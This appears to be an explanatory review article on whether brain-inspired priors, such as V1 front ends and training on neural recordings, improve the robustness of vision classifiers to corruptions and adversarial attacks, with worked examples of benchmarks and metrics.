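# Do biological priors still make large pretrained vision models more robust?

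## What robustness, biological priors and scale mean here

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. A classifier is robust to the extent that it also labels pictures unlike those examples correctly. People easily recognize a cat in fog or in a cartoon, but a network that scores very well on ordinary photographs can fail on both.

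A *biological prior* is a constraint that designers take from the visual system and build into a model's architecture, training data or loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Since 2019, researchers have tried to make networks more robust by adding such priors. Some put a model of the primary visual cortex at the front of a network, and others trained networks to match recordings from animals' brains. Over the same period, much larger networks, trained on far more images and with no biology added, caught up with people on many kinds of distorted images. It is therefore unclear whether a biological prior still adds anything to a model trained with plenty of data and computing power.

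### Three ways to change a picture of a cat

A *common corruption* is a change that degrades an image, such as fog, blur or the blocky artefacts of heavy JPEG compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the test photographs of ImageNet, the field's main collection of labelled images. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), and each has five levels of severity. The rules discourage training on these corruptions, since the aim is to measure how well a network handles kinds of damage it wasn't trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich scored a network by its errors relative to those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that the hardest corruptions would not dominate the average. Many later studies average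 the accuracy instead.

A clean pencil drawing of the same cat is undamaged, but it leaves out the fur, the colour and the sofa and keeps only the outline. In a *domain shift* like this, the kind of image changes but the object classes stay the same. ImageNet-R, a test set from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's labellers had instructions to collect only photographs, so the two sets contrast sharply. Some related test sets, such as ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, also use photographs. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes ImageNet-V2 as a near-duplicate of the original test set, and ImageNet-A as a selection of the images that one standard network most often misclassifies.

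In an *adversarial attack*, an attacker computes a change to the original photograph's pixels that is too small for a person to notice but turns the model's label from "cat" into something else. A budget limits the size of the change. A digital image normally stores the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is a single step. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most four steps, about 1.6% of the full range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The attacker may change all 150,528 values in the image at once, because the budget limits the largest single change (the "L-infinity norm"), not the total.

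*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, fixed the budget at 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images. The convention has spread to other fields, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) also uses 4/255 as its main setting. Robust accuracies at different budgets are not comparable, so a figure means very little unless its budget is reported.

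*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why four steps out of 255 can matter. It starts with a single unit that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker raises each value by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, every change pushes the sum in the same direction. The sum then moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. For the cat photograph at 4/255, that is about 2,360 times m. Random noise of the same strength raises the sum at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of it cancels. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is about 6 times m. To attack a whole network, the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and moves each value in the direction that raises the loss.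 Stronger attacks repeat this in many small steps. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of visible random noise and still fail under a change too small to see.

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average performance from worst-case performance. Accuracy on corrupted images is an average over corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy under the worst change allowed by the budget. Nobody can compute that worst case exactly for a large network, so evaluators run attacks and count the images that are still labelled correctly. This count gives an upper limit on adversarial accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

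This is why weak attacks have often made defences look good. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and mostly assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They exclude classifiers with random components, because randomness can hinder the attacker's calculations without making the classifier much safer. This exclusion matters for biological priors because some models of the visual cortex imitate the noisiness of real neurons.

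### From the retina into a network

Light falls on the retina, whose output cells send signals to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. These early stages help to even out differences in brightness and contrast, but each cell still responds to little more than one point in the scene. The signals then reach the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to edges at particular orientations. V1 has roughly thirty times as many output neurons as the stage before it, according to *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012). From there the signals pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), and each area first responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it. Some V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, according to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*.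 About 100 milliseconds after light reaches the retina, activity in IT differs from object to object, and a weighted sum over a few hundred IT neurons is enough to tell objects apart even when they move or change size. Connections also run backwards along this path, but how far recognition depends on them was unsettled in 2012.

Researchers have brought this system into models at several points. One is a *fixed front end*, a set of filters that behave like known cells and sit ahead of an ordinary network. The designer sets the filters from physiological measurements, and training adjusts only the later layers. The VOneNets in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* model V1 this way, and *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) also models the stages before the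 cortex.

Another route is a *loss on neural data*, or neural regularization. Experimenters record an animal's brain responses to a set of images and give the network the same images during training. The quantity to minimise becomes

total loss = classification loss + λ × neural loss

where the neural loss grows as the network's internal responses depart from the recordings, and λ sets how much that departure counts. The recordings play no part once training ends, so the finished model runs at the same speed as any other of its design.

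A *developmental training schedule* starts with degraded images and restores detail as training goes on, imitating the way a newborn's blurred, low-contrast vision sharpens over months. It changes neither the architecture nor the loss. It closely resembles data augmentation, the routine practice of training on altered copies of the images, so a fair test has to show that the order of the images matters and not just the presence of degraded ones.

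### How much a network takes for granted

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the whole image. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the image is worth detecting everywhere. Later layers combine the filters' outputs over increasingly large areas. The visual system loosely inspired this arrangement, so even a plain CNN has some biologically inspired structure. The biological priors discussed here are additions to that structure.

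A vision transformer has far fewer built-in assumptions about images. A common version cuts the 224-by-224 image into 196 square patches, 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An operation called attention then computes how much weight each patch should give to every other patch and mixes their contents accordingly. From the first layer onwards, a patch showing an ear can take in information from a patch showing a tail. The network has to learn from examples that adjacent patches tend to belong to the same object.

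The usual argument about priors is that a correct assumption leaves a network less to learn, which helps most when training examples are few. With enough examples, the network may learn the same thing without the prior, or learn something better that the prior would have ruled out. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many examples are enough, and it may not apply equally to fog, drawings and adversarial attacks.

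What counts as enough training data has changed a good deal. Standard ImageNet training passes many times over about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with human-checked labels. The largest version of ImageNet, ImageNet-21k, has 14,197,087 images in 21,841 classes. *Web-scale pretraining* uses hundreds of millions or billions of images from the internet, with any accompanying text. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels. Other models learn to match pictures to their captions. Developers then either train the model further on ImageNet or use it to classify a new picture by finding the class description that fits best.

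Web collections differ from ImageNet in content as well as size. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. A network trained on web images may therefore have trained on fog and JPEG artefacts that would be new to a network trained only on ImageNet, so the same ImageNet-C score can mean different things for the two.

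### What a prior adds

The quantity of interest is the *marginal gain*:

marginal gain = robust accuracy with the prior − robust accuracy without it

with training data, model size and augmentation the same on both sides. If any of these differs, the subtraction mixes the effect of the prior with the effect of something else. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, faced this problem with networks that learn without labels, which also used heavier augmentation than usual. To separate the two influences, they trained ordinary labelled networks with the same augmentation and compared those.

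Even in a clean comparison, the measured gain from a prior depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain network scores 40% on corrupted images and the same network with a V1 front end scores 46%. The six-point gain is good evidence that the front end has an effect. Now suppose that the plain network reaches 52% with an augmentation method such as AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits and needs no brain recordings or special layers. That is six points better than the network with the front end. The prior might still be useful as a supplement, but testing this requires training a network with both. If that network reaches 53%, the front end adds one point to what augmentation achieves alone, and repeated training runs would have to show that this is more than chance. An engineer with a large model needs this one-point figure, while the six-point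 figure is of interest to a neuroscientist who wants to know what V1 is good for.

Every such number should be reported with clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. A network that falls from 80% to 50% on corrupted images is still more accurate on them than one that falls from 60% to 48%, although the second loses far less accuracy. A prior can shrink the drop by lowering clean accuracy, which doesn't help a user.

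### Errors like people's

Accuracy does not show which cues a network relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. They asked people and networks to sort 1,280 of these images into 16 classes. *Shape bias* is the number of answers that follow the shape, divided by the number that follow either the shape or the texture. If a network answers with the shape 300 times, the texture 500 times and something else 480 times, its shape bias is 300/800, or 37.5%.

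The shape bias measure excludes the 480 other answers, so a network can have a high shape bias and still recognise little. The images may also skew the result. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) objects that they seem to contain far more texture than shape, partly because texture also fills the background.

A more direct comparison asks whether a network and a person go wrong on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency* for this purpose:

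error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency measures how much two observers agree beyond chance, where agreeing on an image means that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly and a network 70. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so the expected agreement is 0.62. If they actually agree on 70 images, error consistency is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. Zero means no more agreement than chance, 1 means errors on exactly the same images, and negative values mean they tend to fail on different images.

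Error consistency has limits that matter when models become very accurate. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, stress that unequal accuracies limit how high it can go. In the example, the two observers can agree on at most 90 images, so the maximum is about 0.74. The value is zero if exactly one observer is perfect and undefined if both are. It is also noisy. In their simulations, even 400 images left a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide, as large as the whole value in the example. The measure also ignores which wrong answer was given, so a person who calls the cat a dog and a network that calls it a truck count as agreeing. Similar errors do not prove similar processing either, since two different methods can produce the same answers.

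We can ask two questions about a biological prior in a large pretrained model. The first is whether it raises robust accuracy (on corrupted images, under domain shift or under attack) beyond what data and augmentation already provide. The second is whether it makes the remaining errors more humanlike, and so easier to predict. A prior could do one without the other. Someone who supervises a classifier can double-check the images that look difficult, but this works only if the classifier's mistakes fall mostly on those images. A prior that made the mistakes fall there would be useful even if it left accuracy unchanged.

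## 2019 to 2024: training networks to match recordings from the brain

Neural regularization adds a loss term that trains a network to respond more like recordings from an animal's brain. Researchers don't have to decide first which properties of V1 matter, as they do when they build a model of V1 into a network, as in the VOneNets. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) was among the first studies to test whether neural regularization makes a classifier more robust, and later studies borrowed much of its procedure.

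### From a mouse's neurons to a loss

Li and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex of mice because genetic tools make it possible to follow about 8,000 mouse neurons at once. Each mouse had its head fixed in place but could run on a treadmill while grey-scale ImageNet photographs appeared for half a second each. Each experiment used 5,100 photographs, with 100 shown ten times and the rest once, for a total of 6,000 presentations.

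A neuron's response to the same photograph can vary from one showing to the next. The team used the repeated photographs to measure this noise. For each neuron, they compared how much its average response varied between photographs with how much its response varied between showings of the same photograph. They gave less weight to neurons whose responses were mostly noise.

The team could not average out the noise in responses to the 5,000 photographs that appeared only once. They therefore trained a small three-layer network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, the mouse's running speed, and the position and size of its pupil, and used the predictions in place of the recordings. A prediction is always the same for the same input, and it separates the effect of the picture from the effect of running or looking elsewhere. For the 100 repeated photographs, similarities between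 photographs calculated from single presentations had a correlation of 0.39 with those calculated from averages over repeats, compared with 0.73 for similarities calculated from the network's predictions.

Those similarities are what the classifier has to match. For each photograph, the predicted responses of all the neurons form a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average list and scaling the result to length 1 gives a vector e, and the similarity of photographs i and j is

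S(i, j) = e(i) · e(j)

The similarity is 1 if the two photographs produce the same pattern of activity, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Li and colleagues averaged the similarities over eight recording sessions. They could compare a mouse's cortex with a classifier without deciding which neuron corresponds to which unit of the network, because both yield a similarity for the same two photographs.

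During training, the network processes a batch of labelled pictures and then a batch of photograph pairs from the mouse experiment. The first batch gives the classification loss and the second gives the neural loss, which for each pair is

neural loss = [arctanh S_network(i, j) − arctanh S_mouse(i, j)]²

The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so the same error there adds more to the loss. If the mouse similarity is 0.6 and the network's is 0.2, the loss is 0.24. With 0.95 and 0.55, the gap is the same but the loss is about 1.47. S_network is a weighted mix of the similarities at five layers, and training also adjusts the mixing weights. Nearly all the weight ended up on a single layer, usually an early one.

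### A large gain against noise, a small one against attack

The test used a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ResNet-18, a standard CNN with 18 layers. At the highest level of random noise, the network trained with mouse data labelled about 50% of the pictures correctly, against about 20% for the plain network. Training with mouse data slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. A deeper network, ResNet-34, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When Li and colleagues used the raw recordings without the predictive model, most of the improvement disappeared.

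For adversarial attacks, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make the network err on each of 1,000 pictures and reported the median. Under the L-infinity norm, this rose by 36%, from 0.0025 for the plain network to 0.0034 with the mouse data. Both values are smaller than one step in pixel value (1/255), and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about nine times the larger one. For comparison, they gave a median of 0.029 for adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked pictures. They did not intend neural regularization as a specialised defence and suggested combining the two methods. A network that fails at 0.0034 is not secure in practice, but a user would notice the difference between 20% and 50% on noisy pictures.

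### From mice to monkeys

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, went beyond random noise and tested 14 of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C. They used recordings from two awake macaques, whose vision is much closer to ours. The recordings covered the responses of 458 V1 neurons to 24,075 photographs. Like Li and colleagues, they first trained a predictive model, then used it to generate predicted neural responses to all 100,000 training pictures in their classification task. The pictures came from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

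Their classifier was a version of VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN, that took grey-scale images as input. It had two outputs, one for the class and one for the V1 responses, and both depended on the same early layers. The total loss added the errors on the two tasks, and training adjusted their relative weights. No distorted images were used at any stage of training.

Safarani and colleagues divided a network's accuracy on each corruption by the plain network's and averaged the ratios, so the plain network scores 100%. Training on recordings from monkey V1 raised the score to 118%. This gain is relative, so it looks larger than it would in percentage points. If the plain network gets 20% right on a corruption, for instance, a ratio of 118% means 23.6%. Accuracy improved on 9 of the 14 corruptions, in the noise, blur and digital groups, but not for weather as a group. Accuracy on clean images fell from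 49.3% to 46.3%. Safarani and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

One of their checks shows that the method can transfer robustness from one network to another. They trained a network directly on the corruptions, recorded its internal responses to clean pictures, and used those responses in place of the monkey's to train a second network. The second network saw only clean pictures in training, yet in most cases it became almost as robust as the first. Responses to clean pictures can therefore contain what a network needs to cope with corrupted ones. The monkey's V1 responses produced a smaller gain, which suggests that early visual cortex supplies only part of what is needed.

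Matching later stages of the visual system might improve robustness more. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded from inferior temporal cortex (IT) in six macaques and fine-tuned the late layers of their models to resemble it. Their main model was CORnet-S, a CNN whose stages correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT. They varied the training conditions to produce models that resembled IT to different degrees, and measured the resemblance on animals whose data they hadn't used in training. Models closer to IT resisted attacks better, and their errors on individual images were also more like people's. The study is one of the few in this line to address humanlike errors as well as accuracy.

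The improvements carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the IT recordings. This is a serious restriction for a general-purpose classifier, because if the benefit depends on recording responses to the relevant objects, a model with thousands of classes needs a far larger experiment than one with a handful.

### Electrodes on the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, which is cheaper than recording from inside the skull but mixes the signals of huge numbers of neurons. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used EEG from ten people who had looked at 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object. They started with ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN already trained on ImageNet, and continued training it both to classify the photographs and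 to predict the signal at 17 electrodes over 100 time points.

The study tested 24 ways of attaching the EEG predictor to the network, each with ten people and three random starting points, for a total of 720 models. All 24 designs beat the plain ResNet-50 on average. Depending on the design, the average gain was 1.1 to 4.4 percentage points under L-infinity attacks and 1.9 to 8.0 points under L2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change.

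Most of the L-infinity attacks in these averages were very weak. Seven of the ten strengths were 0.001 or less. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit step (1/255), and the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 is more than fifteen times as large. The gains against weak attacks are real, but they are little evidence of accuracy at the budgets RobustBench uses.

Models that predicted the EEG better were also more robust, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. The correlation was strongest for the signal about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. The choice of layers, rather than brain-like features, could have produced some of this correlation. The designs differed in which layers fed the EEG predictor, and those that combined the last two blocks of the network tended to do well on both measures.

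### What happens when the recordings are shuffled

A plain network is a weak baseline for all these methods, because an added loss restricts what a network can learn, and restrictions often help whatever their source. A network with a neural loss may also process extra photographs. Several teams therefore ran a control in which they shuffled the recordings, so that the response to a picture of a dog might become the target for a picture of a bridge. Shuffling keeps the recorded values but removes their relation to the pictures. If shuffled data help just as much, the animal's response to each picture can't explain the gain.

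In *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) used the responses of 392 V1 neurons in three anaesthetised macaques to 270 natural images. Their main network was CORnet-Z, a small relative of CORnet-S with four convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-100. The neural loss compared similarities between pairs of images, much as in the mouse study, and was applied only during the first 10 of 100 passes through the data. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, as did accuracy after training with deliberately wrong labels, the only kind of robustness they tested. Shuffled recordings worked nearly as well in both cases.

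Federer and colleagues also tried random numbers in place of the V1 data. Numbers with the same mean and spread as the V1 data helped, though less than real recordings, while numbers with a mean about ten times as high did not. A short calculation suggests why. Random lists with the V1 mean and spread have an expected similarity of about 0.42 for every pair of images, so the loss keeps the network's responses to different images apart. With the higher mean, the expected similarity is about 0.99, so the loss pushes the network to respond to all images alike. They also found that units in the early layer varied more from image to image after training on V1 data. This evidence suggests that training helped by making responses vary more between images, which does not require recordings from a monkey.

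*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer* (Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues, 2022) used the same recordings with a more flexible loss. The earlier method matched similarities, which forces a whole layer of the network to resemble a few dozen neurons that cover only part of the visual field. The new loss instead passes the layer's activity and the brain's activity through two small networks and rewards correlation between their outputs. This lets training ignore unreliable neurons and irrelevant units. CORnet-Z's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, compared with 49.5% for the earlier method.

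The network trained on shuffled responses came within 0.4 points of that figure, so accuracy again depended little on the match between pictures and responses. But at low and moderate strengths of the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the network trained on the monkeys' real responses did better than the one trained on shuffled responses. At higher strengths, a network trained on random numbers did better than the one trained on real responses. One-step attacks are weak, and a stronger type of attack might have changed the order.

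The studies with predictive models found a larger role for real data, as the table shows.

| Study and measure | No neural loss | Shuffled data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, median L-infinity change needed | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0034 |
| Li and colleagues, median L2 change needed | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Safarani and colleagues, score on corruptions | 100% | 98% | 118% |
| Safarani and colleagues, clean accuracy | 49.3% | 44.7% | 46.3% |
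| Federer and colleagues, errors that fall in the right broader category | 22.8% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Pirlot and colleagues, clean accuracy | 47.4% | within 0.4 points of real data | 52.3% |

In the study by Li and colleagues, shuffled data helped much less than real data against noise, but the shuffled similarities produced about half of the improvement against attacks. People often cite the study as having found no similar benefit from shuffled data, which is true only for noise. Safarani and colleagues have the clearest result in favour of the recordings, because their shuffled data gave no gain on corruptions. In the EEG study, shuffled and random signals both made the network somewhat more robust, but the real signal helped more.

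The disagreement continues. In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) trained CORnet-Z to match recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT together, then tested it on 19 corruptions of CIFAR-100. The combined data produced no significant improvement on any corruption with the loss that Pirlot and colleagues used. VICReg, a loss that also keeps features varied and independent of one another, improved accuracy on four. Randomising the recordings hurt the results badly with one loss, mildly with another and not at all with a third. Whether brain data seem to matter therefore depends partly on the loss used to compare them with the network.

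### The same benefit from the pictures alone

Shuffling breaks every link between a picture and its target, including links that have nothing to do with brains. Two photographs with a bright sky above a dark field are likely to produce similar activity in V1, but their pixels are also similar. We can't tell from a shuffled control which of these similarities helped.

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, separated the two. They took the mouse-based similarities of Li and colleagues and compared them with similarities calculated directly from the pixels of the same photographs. The correlation was 0.83. They then kept the loss and replaced the mouse data. Raw pixel similarity gave some protection against noise and one kind of attack, but not against another. A cruder version worked better:

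- target = 1 if the pixel similarity is above 0.8
- target = −1 if it is below −0.8
- target = 0 otherwise

A network that meets these targets responds in the same way to nearly identical pictures and treats almost all other pairs as unrelated. With ResNet-18 on grey-scale CIFAR-10, training on these targets protected as well as training on the mouse data against random noise and against the Boundary Attack, which starts from a large change to the image and shrinks it while keeping the network's answer wrong. Neither gave useful protection against SimBA, an attack that changes the image in small steps and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the right answer. A hundred photographs were enough to produce some of the gain.

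This result is the strongest evidence against the idea that the benefit depends on brain data. The mouse recordings did contain something useful, but in this setting a simple calculation on the pixels provided it too. The two methods may still differ under attacks with full access to the network's weights, which Li and colleagues used but Attias and colleagues did not. The result also concerns mouse V1, a very early stage of visual processing. An equally simple calculation probably couldn't reproduce the similarities in monkey IT, where pictures of the same object can evoke similar activity even when their pixels have little in common.

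To find the mechanism, Attias and colleagues examined the smallest image changes that fooled each network. The changes that fooled the regularized networks had more coarse structure (broad patches of light and dark) and less fine detail. A network that relies on coarse structure will be less sensitive to noise that varies from pixel to pixel, which fits the large gains on noisy pictures. Deliberate blurring might have the same effect.

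A preference for coarse detail may not fully explain the gain in robustness. Safarani and colleagues reconstructed noisy pictures from the activity of their monkey-trained network, then filtered the originals to match the reconstructions' mix of coarse and fine detail. The reconstructions had cleaner backgrounds and stronger object edges than the filtered pictures, so the network was doing more than blurring. A more recent study, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, also treats the gain against attacks as separate from the preference for coarse detail.

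### How large the tests were

The networks in these experiments ranged from CORnet-Z, with four convolutional layers, to ResNet-50. Most were trained from scratch on the 50,000 small images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or on the 100,000 of Tiny ImageNet. The EEG study used the most training data, since its ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. That is still hundreds of times fewer images than web-scale pretraining uses. None of the classifiers was a vision transformer, and fine-tuning of transformers on brain data came later.

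The baselines were also modest. Safarani and colleagues, for example, augmented their training images only by cropping, flipping and rotating them, and did not compare training on the monkey data with an augmentation method such as AugMix. Attias and colleagues did compare their pixel method with three published robust networks on corrupted images, and it performed worse than they did.

Pirlot and colleagues provide the only direct hint about larger networks. The neural loss raised CORnet-Z's accuracy by 4.9 points but ResNet-50's by at most 0.5, from 68.1% to 68.6%, and stronger settings of the loss lowered ResNet-50's accuracy. The two networks also differed in augmentation and training schedule, so size alone may not explain the smaller gain. The study measured only clean accuracy for ResNet-50, so it is unknown whether any gain in resistance to attack would also have been smaller.

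## 2020 to 2023: a model of primary visual cortex as the first stage of a network

Neural regularization doesn't show which properties of the brain's responses are useful. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, by Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues, introduced the VOneNets in 2020. These networks make the question easier to test because their first stage is a fixed model of primary visual cortex (V1). Each part of the model corresponds to something in V1, so researchers can remove one part at a time and measure what it contributed.

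The team first measured how well the internal responses of 30 CNNs trained on ImageNet predicted those of 102 neurons in macaque V1. They also measured each network's accuracy under very weak adversarial attacks. Networks that predicted V1 better also resisted the attacks better, with a correlation of 0.85. Three of the 30 had adversarial training, and these three predicted V1 best, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them. This correlation doesn't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust, so the team tested this by building a model of V1 into a network.

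### From pixels to noisy responses

The V1 model, or VOneBlock, takes the place of the first stage of an ordinary CNN. In ResNet-50, that stage is a layer of learned filters, 7 pixels by 7, followed by some routine rescaling and pooling. The VOneBlock starts instead with fixed Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges. Its weight at position (x, y) is

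G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) × exp[−½(x′²/σ₁² + y′²/σ₂²)] × cos(2πfx′ + φ)

where x′ and y′ are the position measured across and along the stripes:

- x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ
- y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The angle θ sets the orientation of the stripes, and the frequency f sets how many fit into one degree of the visual field. The phase φ determines whether a light or a dark stripe falls at the centre, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the size of the patch. The filter's output, L, is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by the weight at its position. L is large when the image contains an edge or stripe that matches the filter.

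The designers drew each filter's orientation, frequency and size at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in V1, and its phase from a uniform distribution. They treated a 224-pixel image as covering 8 degrees of the visual field, or 28 pixels per degree. At the highest frequency, 5.6 cycles per degree, a pair of light and dark stripes spans five pixels. Each filter measures 25 by 25 pixels, so it can match much broader patterns than ResNet-50's first layer.

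V1 contains simple cells, which respond to a stripe only in the right position, and complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The VOneBlock has 256 channels of each type, and a channel repeats the same calculation at 56 by 56 positions in the image. The responses are

- simple cell: R = max(0, L)
- complex cell: R = √(L₁² + L₂²) / √2

where L₁ and L₂ are the outputs of two filters that differ only by a quarter of a cycle in phase.

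Suppose L₁ is 0.8 and L₂ is 0.6. A simple cell with the first filter responds with 0.8, and the complex cell responds with √(0.64 + 0.36) / √2, or about 0.71. If the stripes in the image move by half a cycle, L₁ and L₂ both change sign. The simple cell's response falls to 0, but the complex cell's response stays at about 0.71.

The last step adds noise to imitate real V1 neurons, whose spike counts have a variance roughly equal to their mean. The VOneBlock converts each response into an expected number of spikes m in 25 milliseconds, adds noise with variance m, and converts the result back:

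- m = aR + b
- noisy response = R + √m × ε / a

Here ε is drawn anew for each unit and each presentation from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) gives the default settings of the released code as a = 0.35 and b = 0.07.

For the simple cell in the example, m is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.07 = 0.35 spikes, close to the average of 0.324 in real V1 neurons. The standard deviation is √0.35, or 0.59 spikes, which becomes 1.69 on the original scale, about twice the unit's response of 0.8. Even a unit with no response has noise with a standard deviation of 0.76. The network can still recognise objects because the block has about 1.6 million units and later layers combine them. Averaging 100 units with the same response would reduce the standard deviation from 1.69 to 0.17.

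A small trainable layer then reduces the 512 channels to the number that the rest of ResNet-50 takes as input. The noise stays on during training and testing. The VOneBlock predicted the responses of the recorded V1 neurons better than any of the CNNs with standard ImageNet training.

### A large gain against attack and a small one on corruptions

The team compared VOneResNet50 with the plain ResNet-50 and with two specially trained networks without a V1 model. One was adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. The other was trained on images with noise designed to confuse it and on photographs repainted in the style of artworks.

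| Network | Attacked images | Corrupted images | Average of the two | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% | 75.6% |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, noise and style training | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% | 74.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 18 points over the plain network is the average of a 34.7-point gain under adversarial attack and a 1.2-point gain on corruptions. The 1.2-point gain is the relevant figure for classifying foggy or blurred pictures. Clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

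The attacks were also very weak. The team used projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step attack with full access to the network (a "white-box" attack), but let it change each pixel by at most 1/1020 or 1/255 (the L-infinity budget). The larger budget is one step in pixel value, and the smaller is a quarter of a step, which an ordinary image file can't store. VOneResNet50 scored 61.9% at the smaller budget and 30.3% at the larger, where the plain network scored 0.8%. At the usual budget of 4/255, VOneResNet50 was close to chance.

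The team estimated that VOneResNet50 tolerates changes about four times as large as the plain network does at the same accuracy. This substantial effect also appeared with two other CNNs, AlexNet and CORnet-S. But VOneResNet50 still fails at the usual attack budget, so it remains easy to attack. The adversarially trained network was trained on changes four times as large as the strongest L-infinity attack in this comparison, so its near-tie with VOneResNet50 in the table is weak evidence of how the two compare at 4/255.

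The average for corruptions combines large gains and large losses. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images, from 26.1% to 35.7% on images seen as if through frosted glass, and by 5 to 7 points on the three kinds of noise. It fell from 43.6% to 30.1% in fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% at low contrast. The network with noise and style training did much better overall than VOneResNet50, with 52.6% accuracy on corruptions and higher accuracy on clean images. The team suggested combining the V1 model with such training methods but did not test this.

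In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) tested the VOneBlock independently while evaluating their own method. They put it in front of an 18-layer ResNet and trained this network and a plain one on ImageNet with RandAugment, which applies random image edits. Their attacks had L-infinity budgets ranging from about half a pixel step to two steps. The VOneBlock raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 11.9%, while adversarial training reached 43.5%. With the VOneBlock, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.8% on corrupted images and fell from 70.3% to 68.7% on clean images.

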